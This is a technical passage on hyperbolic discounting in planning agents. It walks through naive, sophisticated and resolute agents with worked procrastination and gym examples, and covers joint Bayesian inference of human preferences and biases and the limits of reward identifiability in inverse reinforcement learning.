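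The two kinds of agent differ only in how they predict a′. A naive agent simulates its later self choosing at delay d + 1, as if that self would discount rewards by their distance from today. A sophisticated agent simulates its later self choosing at delay 0, treating the next reward as immediate. Both agents set d to 0 when they act, so only the sophisticated agent predicts its own choices correctly. In Evans and colleagues' program, the two agents differ by one argument in one function call.

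At the gym's front desk, the naive agent predicts its later choice by evaluating exercise at delay 1. Exercising looks worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so the agent expects to do it. The sophisticated agent evaluates the same choice at delay 0, gets −16 + 30/2 = −1, and expects to go home.

Both agents keep d + 1 in the last term of the formula. The sophisticated agent takes its later self's choices as given but still judges the results by its present preferences. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) describes such an agent as selfish. Like a naive agent, it counts costs to its present self more heavily than costs to its future selves, so it can still behave badly while fully aware of its bias.

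The resolute agent can be described in the same notation. It makes the naive agent's plan but does not reset the delay to 0 when it acts. On the fifth step after planning, it still discounts as if it were at the start, so it never has a reason to change the plan. What it does in a given state can therefore depend on how long ago it made the plan, so Skalse and Abate allow policies that depend on the whole history, not just the current state.

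### Why the difference disappears under exponential discounting

If the weight is γ^d instead of 1/(1 + kd), adding the same delay to every option scales their values by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. It therefore doesn't matter whether an agent simulates its later self at delay 0 or at delay d + 1, or whether it resets the delay when it acts. Skalse and Abate prove that the naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are all the same as the ordinary optimal policy in this case.

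With γ = 0.9, for example, joining the gym and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, and all three agents do it. With γ = 0.5, it is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5, and all three go home. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting, as is usual in IRL, therefore doesn't need to determine which kind of planner a person is.

Random error complicates this slightly. The simulated later self in the recursion above makes softmax choices, which depend on both which option is better and by how much. At α = 1, an agent chooses an option that is one unit better 73% of the time. But if γ = 0.5, a naive agent looking one step ahead sees a difference of only half a unit and predicts that it will choose the better option 62% of the time. It expects to be more erratic than it will be, even though its preferences are consistent. The discrepancy vanishes as α grows, and the examples below assume that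 the agent always takes the better option.

Hyperbolic discounting also causes a problem in tasks that never end. The sum of its weights, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit, unlike the sum of exponential weights, so a steady stream of small rewards would have infinite value. Skalse and Abate therefore prove most of their results for tasks that are certain to finish.

All of this assumes that the agent keeps the same discount function throughout its life. The computer scientists Lattimore and Hutter generalise the theory to discount functions that change with the agent's age, which is closer to what Wiegand found among students whose patience drifted over a term.

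### The procrastination problem

The book's next chapter, "Time inconsistency II", gives these agents a task with a deadline. Doing the work has a utility of -1. The reward is 4.5, minus 0.1 for each day of waiting, and arrives the day after the work. The agent has nine days to do the work and gets nothing if it never does.

An agent that does not discount (k = 0) gets 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 by working on day 1 and 3.4 by working on day 2, so it works on day 1. Impatience alone would not make it wait. An exponential discounter who finds the task worth doing does it on day 1, because waiting delays both the work and the reward and makes the reward smaller. Chebolu and Dayan's exponential discounter, by contrast, put the work off because working early did not bring the reward any sooner.

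Now let k = 2, so that the weights are 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. On day 1, the naive agent compares its possible plans:

| Plan | Cost of the work | Reward | Value on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work today | −1 | 4.5/3 = 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Work tomorrow | −1/3 | 4.4/5 = 0.88 | 0.547 |
| Work in two days | −1/5 | 4.3/7 = 0.614 | 0.414 |

Tomorrow is the best day to work, so the agent waits. Putting the job off by a day reduces its felt burden by two-thirds, which slightly outweighs the loss in the reward's value.

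On day 2, working now is worth 0.467 and working the next day is worth 0.527, so the agent waits again. The advantage of waiting grows from 0.047 on day 1 to 0.140 on day 8. On day 9, working later would no longer bring a net benefit, so waiting is worth nothing. Working now is worth −1 + 3.7/3 = 0.233, so the agent does it. On each of the previous eight days, it had expected to work the next day.

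The sophisticated agent cannot simply pick its favourite day, because it has to know what its later selves will do with the chance it leaves them. It can work this out backwards from the deadline:

| Day | Working now | If it waits, the work happens on | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.233 | never | 0 | Work |
| 8 | 0.267 | day 9 | 0.407 | Wait |
| 7 | 0.300 | day 9 | 0.329 | Wait |
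| 6 | 0.333 | day 9 | 0.268 | Work |
| 5 | 0.367 | day 6 | 0.467 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.400 | day 6 | 0.371 | Work |
| 3 | 0.433 | day 4 | 0.507 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.467 | day 4 | 0.400 | Work |
| 1 | 0.500 | day 2 | 0.547 | Wait |

So the sophisticated agent works on day 2. On that day it would still prefer to work on day 3, but it predicts that it would then put the job off until day 4, and a two-day delay isn't worth it.

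The resolute agent also works on day 2, because that was the best plan on day 1. An observer could not tell from the date alone whether an agent keeps its resolutions or distrusts them, but could tell immediately from its choice about the gym.

*Delta Matters*, by Akagi and Kurashima, describes behaviour as time-inconsistent when planned actions differ from executed ones. In this example, only the naive agent's actions differ from its plan. The sophisticated agent's preferences change just as much, but on day 1 it expects to work on day 2, and it does.

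### How sensitive the answer is

As its discounting gets steeper, the naive agent jumps from working on day 1 (at k = 1.8) to waiting until day 9 (at k = 1.9). No value of k makes it work on day 5, because once waiting looks slightly better on day 1, it looks better every day until the deadline. At k = 3, the agent plans on each of the first eight days to work the next day, then finds on day 9 that the work is no longer worth doing, since −1 + 3.7/4 is negative.

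Such a jump limits how much an observer can infer about the strength of the bias from the delay. An agent with k = 1.9 and one with k = 2.5 finish on the same day, and one with k = 1.8 looks perfectly rational.

Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, shows that an extra opportunity to do a task can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier, even if they don't use the extra opportunity. If we add a tenth day to the problem above, with k = 2, the naive agent waits until day 10. The sophisticated agent moves from day 2 to day 1, because the new deadline changes its predictions about what it would do later. It now predicts that it would put the task off on day 2 and do it on day 3, so waiting on day 1 would mean a two-day delay.

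Sophisticated planning is fragile for the same reason. With eight chances to work, the agent works on day 1; with nine, on day 2; and with ten, on day 1 again. Few people probably reason through a chain like this. The model more plausibly predicts a general tendency for people who foresee their own delays to start early and so avoid a long delay.

### Immediate costs and immediate rewards

Evans and colleagues refer readers to O'Donoghue and Rabin's economics article *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) for the formal distinction between naive and sophisticated agents. The article considers a present-biased person who has to do something exactly once. When the cost is immediate, naive people procrastinate, and sophistication reduces the delay. When the reward is immediate, naive people act too soon, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call preproperation, and sophistication makes them act even sooner.

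Self-knowledge can make someone less patient. For example, a bottle of wine might give its owner a pleasure of 4 if drunk this year, 6 next year, 10 the year after and 17 in the fourth year. The owner has quasi-hyperbolic preferences with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so they count all later pleasures at half their value.

A naive owner compares 4 now with 17/2 = 8.5 in the fourth year, and waits. They wait again in the second year, because 6 is still less than 8.5. In the third year they open the bottle, because 10 is more than 8.5.

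A sophisticated owner foresees that they would open the bottle in the third year. Their second-year choice would therefore be between 6 now and 10/2 = 5, so they would open it then. This means their first-year choice is between 4 now and 6/2 = 3, so they open it at once. Someone with no present bias would get 17, the naive owner gets 10, and the sophisticated owner gets 4. Foreseeing temptation helps only if the person can do something about it, and this owner can stop a later self from opening the bottle too early only by opening it even earlier.

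O'Donoghue and Rabin also find that a small present bias can severely harm only naive people when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate. The procrastination problem illustrates the case of immediate costs. With β = 0.9 and δ = 1 in place of hyperbolic discounting, the bias is mild. On day 1, working now is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 3.05, and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.06. The naive agent waits to gain 0.01, and does so every day until the deadline. With forty days available instead of nine, it would wait until the reward no longer covered the cost, losing a net benefit of 3.5 through decisions that each gained it almost nothing. The sophisticated agent never tolerates a delay of more than one day.

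### Partial naivety

Real people probably fall between these extremes, as many of the students in Avery and colleagues' sleep experiment did. Economists represent such a person with a second number, β̂ (beta-hat), which is the present bias the person expects their later selves to have. A person is sophisticated if β̂ = β, naive if β̂ = 1, and partially naive if β̂ is in between.

One might expect a partially naive person to behave somewhere in between as well. The procrastination problem gives a different answer. Take three agents whose actual present bias is β = 0.8, with δ = 1:

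| Expected bias of later selves | Day of work |
|---|---|
| β̂ = 0.8 (sophisticated) | Day 3 |
| β̂ = 0.9 (partially naive) | Day 9 |
| β̂ = 1 (naive) | Day 9 |

With β = 0.8, an agent is willing to put the work off by one or two days, but would rather work now than wait three. The sophisticated agent knows that its later selves will have the same preferences, and predicts that they would work on days 3, 6 and 9 if the job were still undone. So on day 1 it puts the work off until day 3.

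The partially naive agent thinks its later selves have a bias of only 0.9, so it expects them to tolerate no more than one day's delay. It predicts they would work on days 3, 5, 7 and 9. On day 1 it waits for day 3, since 0.8 × 3.3 = 2.64 is better than 2.60. On day 3 it is more biased than it expected, so it waits again, believing it will work on day 5. The same thing happens on days 5 and 7. The agent finishes no earlier than one that foresees none of its bias, even though it correctly foresees half.

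None of these agents learns from experience. By day 7 the partially naive agent has acted against two of its own predictions, but the recursion doesn't record this. A person might well notice, and either set a stricter rule or lose confidence in ever finishing. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* argues that discounting models capture the impulsive side of procrastination but have difficulty explaining which tasks people put off, why doing so often feels bad, and when they finally begin. It instead models an agent that infers its own competence from how a task is going, and so has a motive to avoid learning how competent it is.

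### Agents that look only a few steps ahead

The chapter "Bounded Agents" in the agentmodels.org book describes a planner whose behaviour can look very similar. A reward-myopic agent takes whatever action would be best if everything ended a fixed number of steps, C_g, from now, and then plans again at the next step. With C_g = 5, it ignores any reward beyond a five-step window that moves forward with each step.

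Agents plan like this to save computation, because an optimal planner has to consider every state it might ever reach, while a myopic one considers only those nearby. Myopic planning works well when good short-term choices add up to a good long-term result. In bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, even an agent with C_g = 1 does well, provided its choices are noisy enough that it sometimes tries something new. Myopic planning fails on tasks like climbing a mountain, where each step is more tiring than the one before and the reward comes only at the summit.

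Like the naive hyperbolic discounter, the reward-myopic agent revises its plans at every step and is wrong about how its later self will choose. It behaves exactly like a naive agent whose discount function is 1 inside the window and 0 outside it. In the procrastination problem, an agent with C_g = 1 counts the cost of working but not the reward, so it never works, even on day 9. An agent with C_g = 2 or more counts both at full value and works on day 1. Because of the shape of its discount function, no window makes the reward-myopic agent act like the naive hyperbolic discounter, which waits eight days and then works.

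The remedies would differ as well. If someone ignores the summit because they haven't thought that far ahead, pointing it out may be enough. It may not be enough for a hyperbolic discounter, who has already taken the summit into account and given it a low weight.

The book also uses the delay index for an agent that is short-sighted about learning. This update-myopic agent counts all future rewards, but assumes that it will stop learning from what it sees after a certain number of steps. Suppose two restaurants are side by side several blocks away, one rated 5 and the other 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It could tell by looking through the windows when it arrived. But if the walk is longer than its limit, it expects to choose blindly and get 2.5 on average, so it may settle for a place it already knows is rated 3.

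## What can an observer infer from a time-inconsistent person's choices?

Naive and sophisticated agents can have identical preferences and still behave differently, so an observer who wants to know what someone values also has to work out how that person plans. Evans and colleagues (2016) use a person's actions to infer the person's utilities, beliefs and biases together, an approach called joint inference.

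Evans had already developed models of people with false beliefs and inconsistent preferences in his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*. He notes that false beliefs, or even the possibility of them, make someone's preferences harder to infer.

### Five unknowns

In the 2016 paper, five components define an agent:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

Here p(s) is what the agent believes about the world, such as how likely a restaurant is to be open, and U is its utility function. Y is its type, which can be non-discounting, naive or sophisticated. As before, k sets how steeply it discounts and α how reliably it picks the best option. After seeing the actions a₀ to a_T, the observer applies Bayes' rule to all five components together:

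P(θ | a₀, ..., a_T) ∝ P(a₀, ..., a_T | θ) × P(θ)

Evans and colleagues use a prior P(θ) in which the components are independent and each is uniform within fixed limits. The likelihood is the product of the softmax probabilities that an agent with a given θ would take each observed action in its situation. The agentmodels.org book points out that the delay d does not appear in this product. An agent uses delays only when it imagines its future, and the observer sees only its present actions.

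The observer calculates the probability that someone prefers one restaurant to another by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the agents with that preference, whatever their other components. The observer can do this without deciding which bias the person has. The possibilities also include agents with no bias, so the observer can infer from behaviour that a person plans consistently.

Evans and colleagues do the calculation in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models. They write the agent as a short program that takes a situation and returns a probability for each action. A second program models the observer. For each candidate θ, it runs the agent's program in each situation the person faced and multiplies together the probabilities of the actions the person took. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Utilities and discount rates can take infinitely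 many values, so the program tries only a grid of them.

The agent's planning is a probabilistic inference in WebPPL, so the observer's program contains one inference inside another. *Social cognition*, a chapter of the online textbook ProbMods, recommends this nesting for reasoning about an agent who is also reasoning. Many routes lead to the same place with the same time left, and the program evaluates each such situation only once. Otherwise it could be very slow, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. A researcher can add another bias by rewriting the agent's program, without changing the inference procedure.

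### Two walks past a donut shop

The paper's main example is a walk to lunch. A small street map shows a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth takes a long detour that avoids this donut shop and eats at the café.

Alice's walk makes little sense if she plans consistently. If she wanted a donut, the other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. The paper explains her walk as naive planning. She prefers the café from a distance and does not foresee that she will prefer the donut when she is next to it. Beth has similar preferences but foresees this, so she stays away from the donut shop.

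The model gives each restaurant an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later, so it can represent food that tastes good but feels bad afterwards. On the book's version of the map, the nearer donut shop is four steps from the start and the tempting one is five. The café is seven steps away by the short route and nine by the detour. For illustration, suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, the café is worth 11 on arrival, and k = 1.

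At the start, Alice values the café at 11/8 = 1.375 and the nearer donut shop at 10/5 − 6/6 = 1, so she heads for the café. One step from the second donut shop, she values the donut at 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 and the café, three steps away, at 11/4 = 2.75, so she goes in for the donut.

Beth predicts all of this. From the start, the short route is worth only 10/6 − 6/7 = 0.81 to her, because she knows she would end up eating a donut. The detour is worth 11/10 = 1.1, more than either the short route or the nearer donut shop.

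These walks happen only if the café's utility lies within certain limits. The table varies only the café's utility and leaves out the noodle shop. Walking is assumed to reduce utility very slightly.

| Utility of the café | No discounting | Naive, k = 1 | Sophisticated, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Nearer donut shop | Nearer donut shop | Nearer donut shop |
| 4 to 8 | Café, short route | Nearer donut shop | Nearer donut shop |
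| 8 to 10.4 | Café, short route | Sets off for the café, eats a donut | Nearer donut shop |
| 10.4 to 12 | Café, short route | Sets off for the café, eats a donut | Café, by the detour |
| Above 12 | Café, short route | Café, short route | Café, short route |

An observer who knew the other numbers could conclude from Alice's walk that the café is worth between 8 and 12 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the donut. Evans and colleagues find the same pattern when they run their model on Alice's walk. They conclude that either her choices are extremely noisy or she is naive, in which case the café must be worth more to her than a donut, but not too much more.

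The observer does not know the discount rate k either, so each walk constrains a combination of k and the utilities. With k = 0.5 in the example above, Beth takes the detour only if the café is worth between 9 and 9.2. With k = 2, it has to be worth between 11.4 and 14.9. A steeper discounter needs a better café to make the detour worthwhile, but can be tempted even when the café is very good. The paper's model also fits Beth's walk best when her discount rate and the café's utility are both low or both high.

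### When the walker may be misinformed

Beth's detour also takes her past the noodle shop. Suppose the shop is closed and the observer doesn't know whether she knew that. She may have set out for noodles, found the door locked and gone on to the café.

The model therefore infers both Beth's utilities and her belief about whether the noodle shop was open. If she was confident that it was open, the walk is most probable when she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, the walk is no evidence of how much she likes noodles, because she would never have gone there for them. The observer is left with several possible combinations of belief and utilities. Learning that Beth had read the "closed" sign that morning would rule out that she was looking for noodles and make it more likely that she was avoiding temptation.

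A method would miss this explanation if it assumed full knowledge, and would miss the temptation if it assumed consistent planning. Evans and colleagues allow for both incomplete knowledge and inconsistent planning because a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences, and they want the model to include all of them.

### Two donuts and one detour

One of the paper's inferences comes from watching one person on three occasions. The map varies between occasions, and the changes include a closed road and an extra donut shop. The person eats a donut twice and goes to the café once, taking the same detour as Beth.

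Under a model without time inconsistency, the inference is that the person prefers donuts and that the detour was a random error. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Someone who prefers the café can still buy a donut when temptation is hard to avoid, whereas a preference for donuts gives no good reason to take a long detour around a donut shop.

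A probability of 0.59 favours the café only weakly, at odds of about 1.4 to 1. If the prior treats the two restaurants alike, the odds start even, so the three walks shift them only slightly. The shift is small because the walks could be noise, since a very erratic donut lover might wander off on a detour. The paper reports that the probability rises above 0.59 when the prior makes such erratic behaviour less likely. The contrast with the standard model is more informative than the number itself, because the two models lead to opposite conclusions from the same three walks.

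### How people interpret the same walks

To check whether these inferences are reasonable, Evans and colleagues showed the walks to people. They assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

In their first experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Participants who saw Alice's walk gave the highest rating to the explanation that she gave in to temptation, and those who saw Beth's to the explanation that she avoided it. The lower-rated explanations included wanting variety, liking donuts and liking long walks.

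These participants had a good deal of help. They had already learned from the earlier trips what the walker liked, and the list of explanations included temptation. The researchers had drawn that list from the most common answers in a pilot study.

The second experiment removed this help. Participants saw no earlier trips, did not know whether the walker was well informed, and explained the walk in their own words. The researchers also changed the maps so that the two donut shops on Alice's map could differ in quality and the noodle shop on Beth's was closed. Alice's walk had 31 participants and Beth's had 40.

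This time, people explained Alice's choice by false beliefs or plain preferences more often than by temptation. Some said that she didn't know about the closer donut shop, or that she liked the second one better. The model also ranked temptation below these explanations. Evans and colleagues attribute its ranking to the fact that temptation explains the choice only for a narrow range of utilities.

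As a rough calculation, suppose the café and the donut each have a single utility on arrival, which could be anything from 0 to 10, and k = 1. A naive walker takes Alice's route only if the café is worth between 1.6 and 2 times as much as the donut, which is true of one-sixteenth of the combinations. A consistent walker who doesn't know that the nearer donut shop is open takes the same route whenever they like donuts more, which is true of half the combinations. The walk is therefore eight times as likely under ignorance as under naivety, before considering how common each is. Evidence that Alice likes the café would shift the odds back towards temptation, which fits the difference between the two experiments.

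The paper reports that the model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had sorted the answers into only four categories, one of which was "other".

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three occasions with two donuts and one detour, and 54% inferred that the person prefers the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but that figure is a degree of belief, not the share of people who chose an answer. If every participant had been 59% sure of the café and picked the more likely option, all of them would have picked the café.

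The sample is also small. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, but with one answer from each of 50 people, 7 points is about one standard error. A 95% interval would run from roughly 40% to 68%, so the experiment doesn't show that most people would infer a preference for the café. People were not simply counting visits, though, because then nearly everyone would have said the person prefers donuts.

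### A task finished on the last day

The agentmodels.org book applies joint inference to the procrastination problem in its chapter "Joint inference of biases and preferences I". An observer watches someone who has the same nine days to do the same job, which again lowers their utility by 1. The person waits eight days and does the job on the ninth.

The observer knows the costs of working and waiting but not the initial reward, which could be 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, all equally likely. The noise parameter α is also unknown and ranges from 0.1, where choices are almost random, to 1,000, where they are almost perfectly reliable. The chapter compares two models of the person. The first assumes consistent planning apart from noise, and the second also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting, with k equal to 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

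After eight days of waiting, the person has one last chance to work, and the model that assumes consistency gives a probability of 0.005 that they will take it. A reliable agent who doesn't discount would have worked on day 1 if the reward were 2 or more. The model therefore assigns a probability of about 99% to a reward of 0.5, which is too little to justify the work on any day.

The wider model gives a probability of about 0.2. Most of this number comes from counting the rewards in the table that, ignoring noise, would make a naive agent wait for eight days, and how many of those would make it work on the ninth.

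| Discount rate k | Waits for eight days if the reward is | Then works on day 9 if the reward is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | (never) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (never) |
| 1 | 0.5 or 2 | (never) |
| 2 | 0.5, 2, 3 or 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Any of the eight | 6, 7 or 8 |

Of the 40 combinations of reward and discount rate, 16 fit the eight days of waiting. In four of those 16 the agent works at the last minute, which gives a probability of 0.25 that it will do so. If the agent's choices are noisy, the probability falls to about 0.2, because a noisy agent who found the work worthwhile would probably have done it by accident on an earlier day.

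A probability of 0.2 may still seem low to anyone who has watched students before a deadline. The book explains that the wider model has to allow for people who don't want to do the work at all, and people who discount so steeply that the reward doesn't motivate them even on the last day.

When the person does the work on day 9, an observer using either model has to raise the estimate of the reward, but the two models explain the delay very differently. An observer who assumes consistency now infers that the reward was well above the cost and that the person is extremely erratic, because that model has no other way to explain why someone would pass up a good option eight times and then take it. Only the two noisiest settings, α = 0.1 and α = 1, remain at all plausible.

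The wider model's estimate of the noise hardly changes. In the simplified count, the four remaining combinations have rewards of 4, 6, 7 and 8, so its average estimate of the reward rises from about 3 to 6.25. The person wanted the reward all along and kept putting off the work. The nine days of behaviour are roughly a hundred times more probable under the wider model than under the one that assumes consistency.

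The two conclusions lead to different predictions about the person's next task. With its updated noise estimate, the consistent model predicts that the person would start such a job on the first day slightly more than half the time. The wider model predicts another last-minute finish. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to send a reminder or set an earlier deadline.

### Liking the familiar or failing to look ahead

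The same chapter gives an example with a different bias. Someone repeatedly chooses between chocolate, which they know, and a mystery option that they think has a 30% chance of being champagne and a 70% chance of being nothing. The mystery option is the same every time. The observer knows that champagne is worth 20 to this person and wants to find out what chocolate is worth to them. The first time, the person chooses chocolate.

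A person who plans ahead has a reason to try the mystery option early, because if it is champagne they can have it every time from then on. Trying it is worthwhile unless chocolate is worth more than about 9.2 with two choices to make, or about 16.2 with ten. If the person chooses chocolate instead, an observer who assumes good planning will infer a stronger liking for chocolate the more choices the person has ahead of them.

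But a reward-myopic person, who looks only one step ahead, compares the chocolate with the mystery option's average value of 6 and ignores what they might learn from trying it. They choose chocolate whenever it is worth more than 6, however many choices remain. The book's wider model includes this possibility. As the number of choices grows, short-sightedness explains more of the person's caution in that model, and its estimate of chocolate's value moves further from the estimate in the model that assumes good planning.

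A habit of choosing familiar options can thus look like a strong preference. The book suggests restaurants and media sources as everyday examples, where people know some options well and have never tried others.

### Small worlds

All these examples are tiny. The lunch map has a few dozen squares and four places to eat, and the observer knows the whole map, the possible actions and exactly when each reward arrives. Someone watching a real person would have to guess what options the person was considering and when they expected to feel the consequences.

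The computation needed to try every candidate also grows quickly. If each of three kinds of restaurant has an immediate and a delayed utility, and the program tries ten values for each utility, it has a million combinations to test before it considers beliefs, discount rates or noise. Evans and colleagues describe their paper as only a first step and list more realistic settings as a priority.

Later research has inferred related limitations from richer behaviour. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob et al., 2024) infers people's goals together with how much computation they put into planning. It tests this on routes, what people say and human chess games. Its models match or beat models that treat mistakes as softmax noise, and the inferred computation correlates with chess players' skill. This shows that joint inference can work outside toy grids, at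 least for limits on planning. The paper doesn't show that it works for time inconsistency, which is harder to check because there is no equivalent of a chess rating for how strongly someone is tempted.

### Biases written by hand

The observer can find only explanations that a programmer has included. In the first experiment with people, one explanation offered was that the walker wanted variety after two trips to the café. The model cannot represent this, because its utilities stay the same from one lunch to the next.

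The wider model has similar gaps in the procrastination example. Chebolu and Dayan's simulated students finished late for several reasons, including waiting for a more interesting study. The model leaves out this reason, so an observer using it would have to describe a patient student who waited for a better study as indifferent, erratic or biased.

The results also depend on which parameter values the programmer allows. In the simplified count above, leaving out k = 4 would reduce the probability of last-minute work from 0.25 to 0.125, even though the person's behaviour would be the same. A longer record of behaviour would make some of the programmer's choices matter less, but not all. Skalse and Abate prove that some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the observer has unlimited data and knows how the person discounts.

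*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) starts from the premise that any such list is incomplete. People may depart from good planning in systematic ways that nobody has described yet, which is a reason to try to learn the biases from data. The paper grants that if we knew all of people's biases in advance, it would be better to use that knowledge.

Still, an incomplete list of explanations for human error can be better than a single explanation. The standard method also relies on a hand-written theory of error, since it assumes with probability 1 that errors are random. Evans and colleagues include random error as one possibility among several, so their model can still attribute choices to noise when none of its biases fits.

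### Human judgement as the yardstick

The experiments compare the model's inferences with people's opinions about a fictional walker, shown only as a line on a map. The walker had no real preferences, so agreement can show that the model interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct.

Other research supports the idea that people interpret choices in roughly this way. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* reports experiments in which a model that infers preferences from choices predicted people's judgements. The participants did not expect others to choose perfectly. But people who use the same method can also make the same mistakes. For example, observers with a strong folk theory of temptation might think someone gave in to temptation when that person had only changed their mind about lunch.

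Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard. One is to simulate agents with known utilities and check whether the model recovers them. This tests the calculation but provides little evidence about people, because the simulated agents have exactly the biases the programmer gave them.

Another way to check a model's inferences is to ask the people whose choices it interprets. Avery and colleagues did something close to this when they recorded students' ideal bedtimes, their actual sleep and their later regrets. Researchers could give a model only the sleep records and test whether it predicts the ideal bedtimes and regrets. If it did, its inferences would track what the students said they wanted, which is better evidence than a stranger's guess. That would not settle whether a student who sets a bedtime on Monday morning is a better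 authority on their own preferences than the same student at 1 a.m.

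## Do choices reveal the reward once the bias is allowed for?

Evans and colleagues' observers saw only a few actions and chose among hypotheses that a programmer had listed. Longer records of behaviour would reduce their uncertainty but might not remove it. A person's reward function is identifiable only if unlimited data would single it out.

Skalse and Abate prove that many reward functions can fit a person's choices even when an observer knows exactly how that person discounts and plans, and has watched them long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. They also prove that some of these reward functions imply different conclusions about what the person should do. Economists usually have a harder problem, because they must estimate the discounting from the same choices.

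### What stays open when the discounting is known

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions. Someone with α = 1 who gets up 73% of the time values getting up one unit more than sleeping, but the two values could be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. An observer can therefore subtract the same number from the value of every action in a state without changing the behaviour predicted there.

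Let Φ(s), the potential of state s, be the number to subtract in that state. If the person discounts exponentially, by a factor γ per step, the observer can make the change by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from a state s to the next state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell described this method, called potential shaping, in 1999. The additions cancel along the way because entering s′ adds γΦ(s′), and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′), which the person discounts by γ.

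Under other discount functions, they do not cancel from every distance. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 halves a reward that comes one step after an immediate one. Seen from one step earlier, the later reward loses only a third of its value relative to the other. Skalse and Abate therefore define shaping by its effect on values. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by naive potential shaping if, for every state and action,

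Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value a naive agent expects from taking action a and then following the plan that looks best today. Sophisticated potential shaping uses the same equation, but with values based on the choices the agent correctly predicts it will make later.

Skalse and Abate prove that a naive softmax agent's behaviour determines its reward function exactly up to naive potential shaping, and that the same holds for sophisticated agents and sophisticated shaping. Every choice of potential gives another reward function that fits the same behaviour. The proofs cover tasks with a maximum number of steps. Skalse and Abate leave open the exact answer for resolute agents, because a resolute agent's choices can depend on how much time has passed while its reward function cannot.

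*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much freedom remains in the reward function when the agent discounts exponentially. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

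### Two people at the gym

Carl has the rewards from Skalse and Abate's gym example, and Dana has different ones invented for this reference. Both are naive, weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), and get 0 for going home.

| | Buy membership | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits | Joining, compared with going home | Exercising after joining, compared with going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | −1 | −16 | 30 | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
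| Dana | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 + 0/2 = −1 |

Carl joins because he expects to exercise. Dana likes being a member and never plans to exercise, since it would take effort and bring her no benefit. The differences in value between their options are the same, so softmax gives them the same choice probabilities. At α = 1, each joins 73% of the time and, after joining, goes home 73% of the time.

Without discounting, Carl does best to join and exercise, which is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13. Dana does best to join and go home, which is worth 1, because exercising as well would lower her total to 0. An observer could not tell whether to encourage either of them to exercise, however long they watched.

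Carl and Dana are two of infinitely many possible people who have different rewards but behave the same way. Let e be the reward for enjoying the benefits, which is 30 for Carl and 0 for Dana. For any e, the behaviour stays the same if the reward for exercising is −1 − e/2 and the reward for buying the membership is the smaller of 1 and 1.5 − e/12. Without discounting, exercising is the better choice after joining whenever e is above 2, but the behaviour doesn't show whether e is above or below 2.

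A single fact from outside the observed choices can determine e. If the observer knows that buying the membership has a reward of −1, perhaps because they know how much the fee matters to this person, then e must be 30.

The same fact would not help with a sophisticated person. A sophisticated person with Carl's rewards expects to go home after joining, so at the front desk they consider only the reward for buying. We can already infer from their behaviour that this reward is −1, but we can't learn anything more from it about exercise. They would behave the same way if their rewards were −1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits, even though exercise would then not benefit them.

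### How general the problem is

Skalse and Abate's Theorems 8 and 9 extend this beyond the gym example. In both, the observed person uses a discount function d₁, and someone wants to use the inferred reward function with a discount function d₂ to decide what to do. The theorems apply to naive, sophisticated and resolute softmax agents with any amount of noise.

Theorem 8 applies whenever d₁ and d₂ differ for at least one delay that can occur with the given number of states. It guarantees that there is at least one environment in which, for every reward function R₁, some other reward function R₂ produces the same behaviour as R₁ under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂. Unless the person discounts exponentially at rate γ, R₂ can also have a different best policy from R₁ under exponential discounting at that rate.

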